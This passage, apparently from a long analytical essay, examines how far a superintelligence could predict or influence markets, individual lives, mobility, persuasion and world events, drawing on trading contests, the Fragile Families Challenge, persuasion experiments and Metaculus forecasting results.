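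Academic studies have also found small but potentially valuable patterns. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained various models on six decades of US share prices. Their best neural networks explained about 0.4% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns, which corresponds to predicting the direction correctly about 52% of the time. Trading costs and the trades' own effect on prices would take a large part of the profit.

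Lopez-Lira (2025) claims in *Can Large Language Models Trade?* that language models are good at forecasting price movements from headlines, and charts the value of a portfolio that trades on such forecasts from 2022. Tests of this kind need very careful timing. Wang tried a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. It seemed to earn 32 basis points per trade when he matched headlines to prices by date. When he had it trade at the next market opening after each headline was published, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version was trading on news that hadn't been published yet.

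Language models may also have memorised past market movements from their training data. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, whether individual shares had risen or fallen during 20-day periods in 2022, and it was right 75% of the time. This ability largely disappeared for periods after its training data ended.

### Language models as traders

Live tests avoid both problems, but so far they have been short. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1 in October and November 2025, six leading models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money for 17 days. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489, while the other four lost between $3,081 and $6,267. Together the six lost about 28%. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) points out that the contest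 had no comparison with holding Bitcoin. The models could borrow up to 20 times their stake, so a 5% price move could wipe out a position. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* reports that Nof1 warned its early results "may be the result of luck".

The next round tested eight models for about two weeks on tokens that follow US technology shares, under four sets of rules. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. It also cites a blogger who tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two. These rounds cannot show which model is the best trader, but they do show that the models repeatedly traded too often and lost much of their money to fees.

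Barton and colleagues had much larger samples. In their first fleet, members of the public funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency. After 21 days, only 16% were profitable and the median account had lost about half its value, though each trade carried an unusually high fee of 2.3%. The second fleet mostly used simulated money at live prices. In four days of August 2026, its agents made money on 41% of 353 completed trades, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. The simulation did not include price impact, so the agents would probably have done worse with real money.

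*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on past data. Ten leading models traded shares from China's CSI 300 index over 548 trading days, with company names and dates hidden so that the models could not rely on memory. Five of the ten beat the index, which rose by 36.9%, and the best returned 85.3% (Klement, *AI cannot pick stocks*). But Zhu and colleagues estimated how much of each return came from the general rise in the market and from favouring broad types of shares. The remainder, called alpha, might come from skill at choosing individual shares. It was close to zero for one model and negative for the other nine.

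Wang's results agree. He tested six small and mid-sized models on three periods of the US market, in 91 runs altogether. The models could choose from 56 large companies. The table gives the range of the models' average returns when names and dates were hidden. SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, and the last column shows a mechanical rule that bought shares whose prices were trending upwards.

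| Period | Language models | SPY | Trend rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | −0.6% to +8.1% | +12.1% | +19.0% |
| 2022 | −8.4% to +1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% |
| 2020 | +0.9% to +25.4% | +17.2% | +67.4% |

The models did better than SPY in 2022 mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. In the crash of 2020 they sold near the bottom and bought back late. Wang could not distinguish any run's alpha from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The companies the models picked also did no better than random ones from the same industry. The models tended to buy shares with good news, but good news did not predict the next week's returns. Two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines.

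A single run is weak evidence about whether a model has an advantage. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The typical standard error of alpha over one year was 7.2 percentage points, so it would take about 23 years of similar data to clearly distinguish an advantage of 3% a year from luck. A three-week contest is far too short to detect it. Wang's average over all the runs is more informative, and it makes a large advantage unlikely for these models in these conditions. It doesn't rule one out for stronger models or for systems with better data.

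In *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for the S&P 500 fund SPY, but it had a larger fall along the way. The account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain is not evidence that a language model can trade, and less than six months is too short to rule out luck. *LiveOption* (2026) tested AI agents on trading options, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset's price, and typical returns were negative in every task. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest in simulated US share trading, where models that could explain finance well often failed to trade profitably.

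Public tests may underestimate what AI can do. The agents usually lack the private data and fast execution that hedge funds have, and the owner of a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, makes this point in the Business Standard article and predicts that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

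### What a superintelligence could gain from markets

These tests show that current language models are poor traders, but Medallion suggests that a better trader could make a lot of money. Any one pattern would fade as the machine traded on it, so to keep its advantage it would need to find new patterns faster than the old ones disappeared. Cheap research would help by letting the machine look for pricing errors in thousands of small markets that no human firm considers worth studying.

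A trading machine's speed advantage would last as long as its rivals were slower. Guinn's *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives its machine a five-second lead. If $1 billion of a share changes hands in a normal trading day, only about $214,000 changes hands in an average five seconds, so the machine would have to make a small profit a great many times to earn a large sum.

A superintelligence might also know things that no one else could, because they depended on its own work. An AI that had secretly invented a much cheaper battery could bet against the makers of existing batteries before announcing it, if the law allowed. Other traders could not compete this advantage away through research unless they discovered the invention. But the AI's trades might give them a clue, since a large, unexplained fall in battery shares would make people look for the cause.

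A superintelligence could also benefit from markets without beating them. The price of oil for delivery next year, or the interest rate on a ten-year bond, combines the research of many people who lose money when they are wrong. Anyone can look it up for almost nothing, and prediction markets offer similar forecasts of world events. An AI that runs an airline could use the oil price to plan its fuel costs and save effort for questions that no market covers.

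Such prices need some interpretation because they include a reward for bearing risk as well as a forecast. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that prices would also become less accurate if all traders relied on them and nobody did research. If the machine's forecast differed sharply from the price in a busy market, the machine might have found an error or missed something that other traders knew. Its record in earlier disagreements would help it judge which was more likely.

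## How predictable individual people are, and whether they can be influenced anyway

People are in some ways easier to predict than markets. A pattern in share prices soon disappears once traders notice and exploit it, but a neighbour who takes the same train every morning will go on taking it even if a thousand people notice. But researchers who used a great deal of data to predict how children's lives would turn out did little better than a rule of thumb.

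### Predicting lives six years ahead

The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. The data included 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine.

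In the Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for the same families when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had faced eviction or material hardship, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. This was easier than a true forecast, in which they would have seen none of the outcomes.

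The organisers scored each entry by

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is about 2.5% smaller.

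The organisers also built a simple model that used just four facts. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this model, and many were worse. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth. They also tended to be wrong about the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes.

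The six outcomes were probably not an unlucky selection. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53). But complicated models did little better than simple ones. A model given only the child's sex and height at nine, relative to others of that age, predicted height just as well. Across all the outcomes, the median gain over a model given a single fact was 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning methods and only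 half of the available families, and they leave open how well newer AI models would do.

### Why the predictions failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model had predicted.

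The model predicted that a boy referred to as Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. Charles attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother then banned him from the basement and his grades recovered. A girl referred to as Bella had a happy, stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles's move to the basement and the death of Bella's father both happened after the children were nine, so the earlier surveys could not have recorded them.

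In other cases the surveys had missed something that already existed. Lola's grades were much better than predicted. Her mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and the surveys had not asked about neighbours. Another girl, Hennessey, had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest available answer, and it put her in the same group as children whose mothers did not fight with them or call the police.

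Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error of any such prediction into two parts:

squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from misjudging the average for those people. Suppose children with exactly the same survey answers have an average grade of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The irreducible error is 0.6², or 0.36, and the learning error is 0.2², or 0.04, so predicting the average exactly would remove only a tenth of the total error.

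More data can reduce one kind of error while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. Surveying more families helps the model estimate averages, but it doesn't change how much children with the same answers differ. Asking more questions makes fewer children look identical, but it leaves the model with fewer examples of each kind of child. If each of the 12,942 pieces of information were a yes or a no, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

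A superintelligence might escape part of this problem. If it understood families well, it would not need thousands of examples to see why a helpful neighbour matters. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that human experts understand the course of people's lives this well, but a better mind might. They define irreducible error relative to a fixed set of survey answers, so a forecaster who could interview Lola or Hennessey would remove some of it. The error caused by deaths and other events of the next six years would remain. The study's interviews did not show how much of the error comes from each source, so the Challenge's low scores do not measure the best possible forecast. They do show that thousands of ordinary facts about a child, combined with good statistical methods, are not enough to predict most of the child's future.

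### Where people go and what they say

Over shorter periods, people can be very predictable. In 2010, the physicist Chaoming Song and three colleagues published *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, an analysis of three months of phone records from 50,000 people. Each record showed which phone mast had handled a call or message, and therefore roughly where the person was. The researchers used these records to estimate how often the best possible algorithm could predict someone's next location from their past movements.

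They first measured the entropy *S* of each person's movements, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about where the person will be next. If someone visits *N* places, the highest possible success rate Π satisfies

*S* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1).

A typical person had an entropy of about 0.8 bits, which is less uncertainty than a coin toss. With that entropy, the formula gives Π ≈ 0.93 for someone who visits 75 places. Song and colleagues found a predictability ceiling of about 93% for most people, including those who regularly travelled long distances.

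The 93% is an upper limit on how accurately people's movements could be predicted, though it is often quoted as an accuracy someone achieved. *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life*, a 2012 smartphone study, tested four prediction methods, and the best reached 78%. The two studies used different people and different data, so we can't use the gap between the figures to measure how much prediction could improve. Both figures owe a lot to people spending most of their nights at home.

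Language models can also predict what people will say about themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person would. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, the tests included a long survey of social attitudes, a personality questionnaire, economic games and social science experiments. The participants took every test twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always repeat their answers.

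On the attitude survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation with this score gets 68% right, not 85%. Many answers are easy to guess from a few facts about a person. Simulations given only a participant's age, sex, race and political ideology scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interview added around 14 points. In a summary of the revised results, Park and colleagues report 83% from interviews, 82% from survey answers and 86% from both together, so a two-hour interview apparently gave the model little information that a good questionnaire would not.

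Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called Centaur to predict choices in psychology experiments, using about 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' existing models did, and it also worked on some experiments that differed from those in its training. It usually predicts the next choice in an experiment given all the earlier ones, so its predictions are often for a few seconds ahead.

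*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. That is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind. For a machine built just to predict people, the objection would matter only in situations unlike any in the machine's data, where knowing the mechanism might help a great deal.

### Single lives and averages

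These results do not conflict with those of the Fragile Families Challenge. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted opinions that people already held, and Centaur predicts what someone will do next in a task they have already started. Participants in the Challenge had to predict outcomes six years ahead, with illness, divorce, new friends and changes of school possible in between. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that their pessimism may not apply to predictions over a very short period, such as a day.

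Predictability also depends on the kind of outcome. A child's height at nine largely determines their height at 15, but no similar fact determines whether the family will be evicted. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives an example of misleading predictability from scientists' careers. A scientist's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers each have at least *h* citations. It never falls, so anyone who knows today's value can make a good guess at next year's. Predicting whether a scientist's future papers will be important is much harder.

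The scores also measure different things. If 5% of families face eviction, someone who predicts that no family will is right 95% of the time. The same predictions score slightly below zero under the Challenge's formula, because they don't help find the families at risk. A success rate of 93% for movement and an *R*² of 0.2 for grades are therefore much closer than they seem.

Averages are usually easier to predict than what one person will do. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a 20% chance of moving house next year, independently of the others, and that nothing in the data shows who will move. The number of movers will still probably be between 1,920 and 2,080, because the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40. A removal company or a government needs only this total to plan for the year.

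The calculation fails if people copy each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers split the others into eight groups and also showed them how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group began with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference between them came from chance and from people's influence on each other.

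The same song could be a hit in one group and a failure in another. When Salganik, Dodds and Watts made the download counts more prominent, the most popular songs became even more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs those would be. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

A superintelligence would have had the same trouble naming the winners before the experiment started, because which song becomes a hit depends partly on who happens to arrive first and what they click on. After a few hundred downloads, a good forecaster could have seen which songs were ahead and revised its prediction. Social influence makes early forecasts worse, but it may improve later ones because a song that is already popular tends to stay popular.

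### Chaos in the brain

None of these studies shows that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. A better survey might have found out about Lola's neighbour, and a better model might have predicted more from the same answers. Heninger and Johnson make the stronger claim that chaos in the brain makes some behaviour impossible for any forecaster to predict.

Heninger and Johnson base part of their argument on experiments. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. According to AI Impacts, the Lyapunov time of this chaos (the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7) is typically less than a second.

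Much less is known about the brain as a whole. Electrodes on the scalp record activity that looks unpredictable, but researchers have trouble telling chaos from random noise except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures. Heninger and Johnson say it is not fully settled whether the brain is mostly chaotic, whether errors at the scale of atoms can grow until they affect what a person does, or how much any of this changes behaviour. They think chaos probably makes some important behaviour inherently unpredictable. They also find it plausible that some human abilities depend on the brain amplifying atomic uncertainty, but AI Impacts acknowledges that practically all neuroscientists believe the brain can be modelled without quantum mechanics.

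AI Impacts goes further than its figures allow when it claims that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics permits would stop matching the original within a second, wherever the brain is chaotic. As in the pinball game, the forecast horizon also depends on the size of the starting error. If the Lyapunov time is half a second, and the copy begins with an error a millionth of the size that matters, the horizon is

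½ × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 7 seconds.

Seven seconds is still very short, so the correction makes little practical difference to simulating a person's next week neuron by neuron.

A more important gap in the argument is that chaos in neurons doesn't necessarily make behaviour unpredictable. Someone who intends to catch the 8:10 train will walk faster if they leave the house late. Their neurons may fire in a different pattern every morning, but they keep correcting their actions until they reach the platform. Chaos in their brain activity could change the exact words they say to the ticket inspector without changing where they are at 8:10. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is clearly predictable, and suggests that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at those times, or that the chaos may have stable statistics.

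AI Impacts also suggests that a detailed brain simulation, like a weather simulation run too far ahead, might do worse than the rules of thumb people use when they imagine themselves in someone else's position. Park and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their simulations predicted a good share of each person's answers using only what people had said, with no information about their neurons. So chaos may rule out predicting people by simulating their whole brains, but leave other methods largely unaffected.

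### When people learn of the prediction

Unlike a storm, a person might change course because of a forecast. If a waiter announces that a customer will order the fish, a customer who dislikes being predictable can order the steak instead. A forecast that changes the outcome once people learn of it or act on it is called a self-affecting prediction.

In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable even if nobody announces the prediction. Suppose a predictor has all the relevant facts and enough computing power to work out what someone will choose, and that person wants only to prove the predictor wrong. If the person has the same facts and computing power, they can repeat the calculation to learn the prediction, then do the opposite.

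David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both the predictor and the avoider could finish their calculations. Each has to work through all of the other's reasoning. If each needs to calculate for longer than the other, no amount of time is enough for both, so in any contest at least one must fail to finish. Scriven could be right that a powerful enough avoider can defeat any given predictor, and a determinist could also be right that a powerful enough predictor can predict any given avoider.

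On their account, the outcome depends on who can do more calculation. A superintelligence that kept its prediction secret would have no special difficulty predicting a stubborn customer, because the customer could not reproduce its reasoning. The customer's best defence would be to decide by tossing a coin. The machine could then do no better than give the correct odds, unless it could predict the toss.

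Forecasts for large groups are often public, and economists showed long ago that a public forecast can still come true. Herbert Simon did this for elections in 1954. In the same year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about economic events such as prices. Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody had published a forecast, or if the published forecast were an even race. When a poll shows the candidate ahead, some voters switch to the underdog, and the candidate's share becomes

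*f*(*p*) = 60 − 0.2 × (*p* − 50),

where *p* is the published forecast as a percentage. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the result is 58%, and the forecast is wrong because people believed it. But a forecast of 58.3% produces a result of 58.3%.

The forecaster can always find a number like this if a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the result. The result must lie between 0% and 100%, so if we plot it against the forecast, the curve starts on or above the line where the two are equal and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the line somewhere. This argument doesn't apply to the customer in the restaurant, whose choice jumps from fish to steak as soon as the forecast changes. A forecaster also has to know how people will react to the forecast, and a mistake about that can be as damaging as a mistake about how they would have voted without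 it.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if it were announced. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, but they may leave their money where it is if the forecaster announces that the bank is safe. The forecaster can then choose the outcome by choosing which forecast to announce.

A later experiment with the music website suggests that a false claim can work in this way, within limits. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes how researchers inverted the download rankings so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time. The market as a whole did not reverse, partly because the very best songs recovered. The researchers changed what visitors did as a group with little idea of what any one visitor would do.

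### Influence without prediction

AI Impacts argues that if nobody can simulate a person's brain, a superintelligence cannot test thousands of messages on a simulation and choose the one that works. It thinks the limit on persuasion might be fairly low, and suggests looking at how well the most capable human manipulators do. Being unable to simulate someone matters only if persuasion depends on detailed prediction. A persuader can also watch how someone responds and adjust, or use arguments that work on many people without knowing who will accept them.

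In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers compared these changes in rating with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

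The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the top prize was £1,000 for every group except the random members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and had weeks to prepare. Later, 43 of the 56 debaters came back after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

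| Persuader | Average shift in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. So at least in this kind of conversation, highly skilled people fell well short of the best possible performance.

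The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to change attitudes more. The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how persuasive they were.

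The AI did not need a detailed forecast of the other person's thoughts to do this. The researchers had told it to focus on providing information, and that approach worked on average across all ten topics. In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that tailoring messages to the individual mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model. Current systems already beat experts without predicting each person's reactions, though a system that could do so might do better still.

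The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to give money to charity. After a conversation with the AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

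Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave. A single conversation therefore falls far short of the precise, long-term control of a person that Heninger and Johnson doubt is possible. Repeated conversations might have longer-lasting effects, but the experiments did not test that.

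The setting also favoured the AI in some respects. Copying and pasting was disabled, so the canvassers could not send prepared text, which a real fundraiser could do. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might have done better than any debater. No experienced salespeople or negotiators took part. The result agrees with other recent studies in which language models matched or beat ordinary people at persuasion, whereas earlier models had been no better than people on average. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do.

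The experiments are evidence against the broad idea that human experts are near the limit of persuasion. But no participant could lose more than a £1 bonus, so the experiments do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

A fair test of that prediction would compare AI with human swindlers, or with salespeople who get customers to buy things they will regret, but researchers could not ethically let the victims lose much. Outside the laboratory, a swindler can succeed without being very persuasive or knowing in advance who will believe the story. If one person in a thousand sends money, a swindler who messages a million people will have a thousand victims, and an AI can hold a separate conversation with everyone who replies.

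## Forecasting elections, wars and other events: whether there is room above the best humans

Elections and wars depend on the choices of many people, who may react to each other and to the forecast itself. But forecasters have an advantage over anyone trying to predict a single life, because they can answer hundreds of questions a year and soon find out how they did. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting much easier to test than their prediction about persuasion.

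### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been a good one. Researchers therefore judge forecasters over many questions, usually by the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For *N* questions with forecasts *f* and outcomes *o*,

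Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 1. (Some researchers use an older version that runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are twice as large.)

Even a forecaster who gets every probability exactly right will have some error. Suppose an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *p*. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, so the expected score is

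*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

For a candidate with a 70% chance, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating a different probability *f* adds (*f* − *p*)² to the expected score. A forecaster who said 90% would score 0.25 on average, the same as one who said 50%.

Better information can reduce *p*(1 − *p*) itself. Suppose public polls give the favourite a 70% chance in each of 100 elections. A forecaster with better polls might find that 50 of the favourites have a 90% chance and the other 50 have a 50% chance. The expected scores for the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a forecaster who uses only the public polls. Both forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities, but the one with better polls can tell safe favourites from shaky ones. How far anyone could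 outperform the best humans depends on how much further they could sort events in this way.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Someone who gives the correct odds of heads on a coin toss scores 0.25, and someone who gives the correct odds of rolling a six scores 0.14, although neither has any foresight.

### The Good Judgment Project

Most of what researchers know about skill in this field comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and his colleagues entered in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011. Thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile by a certain date. Sotala reports that the superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, on the scale from 0 to 2, while the project's other forecasters scored 0.37. By the end of the second year, the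 superforecasters' score was 0.07. The superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, but they also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports.

Some of the gain came from teams. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that volunteers in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. In the second year, the project grouped the superforecasters together, and they became about 50% more accurate. The questions changed from year to year, so the drop from 0.25 to 0.07 does not measure the effect of teamwork alone.

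According to Sotala, the superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters were about events 100 days away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues for a bigger difference, 300 days against 60. The figures may differ because the second comparison covers only how well people distinguished events that would happen from events that would not, which is one part of accuracy.

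By either measure, anyone who took ordinary forecasters' performance as the limit would have been badly wrong. In a chaotic system, a forecaster needs exponentially better measurements to see three times as far ahead. The superforecasters saw that much further with much the same news as everyone else, so most forecasters must have been losing accuracy through poor reasoning or lack of effort. We can infer little from this about how much accuracy the superforecasters were still losing.

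### Several years ahead

Tetlock's earlier research was much less encouraging. Sotala quotes the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman as saying it found that highly educated experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner say that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term forecasting was impossible because history is too complex. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could have said how.

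The thought experiment is a good argument against anyone being able to predict the course of a century. The experts' failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that their kind of knowledge didn't help. Before 2011, someone could have used the same reasoning to conclude that nobody could forecast the coming year much better than an ordinary volunteer.

Accuracy also declines faster on some questions than on others. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

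Few results cover the years in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Good general forecasters could therefore match specialists up to three years ahead, but 38 questions are too few to reveal a small difference.

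### AI against professional forecasters

The strictest comparison of people and AI comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which tests AI systems, or bots, against professionals chosen for their records on the site. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professionals answered 99 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see what the professionals had said.

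Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten best bots, which it had picked by their results on other questions. It then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the professionals gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave 50%, the bots would score about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table shows the bots' average score per question in each tournament. The summer 2026 figure is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

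| Tournament | Bots' average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 49% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 60%. They would score −1.25 if they gave it 59.3%. The 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals might have been somewhat better, or the bots slightly better. The gap was smaller in summer, but Wilson reports that the change since spring was not significant.

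Individual professionals remained ahead of individual bots. Professionals held nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The bots evidently gained more from averaging than the people, presumably because a single bot makes more erratic mistakes, which partly cancel out. Adding weak bots did not help, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

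On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Anyone can enter the Cup, and hundreds of people and bots entered this one. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth and people came third and fourth, but it does not give the winning margin. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

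The Cup is a weaker test than the contests with the professionals. It lasts four months and has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), so winning against hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill. Many of the best human forecasters do not enter. Entrants also score more the longer they stay close to the right answer, which favours bots because they can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions. Still, an AI had already come third in the spring Cup, so the September result was not an isolated success. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

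A third set of results comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the startup Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which the institute called a first for any AI system.

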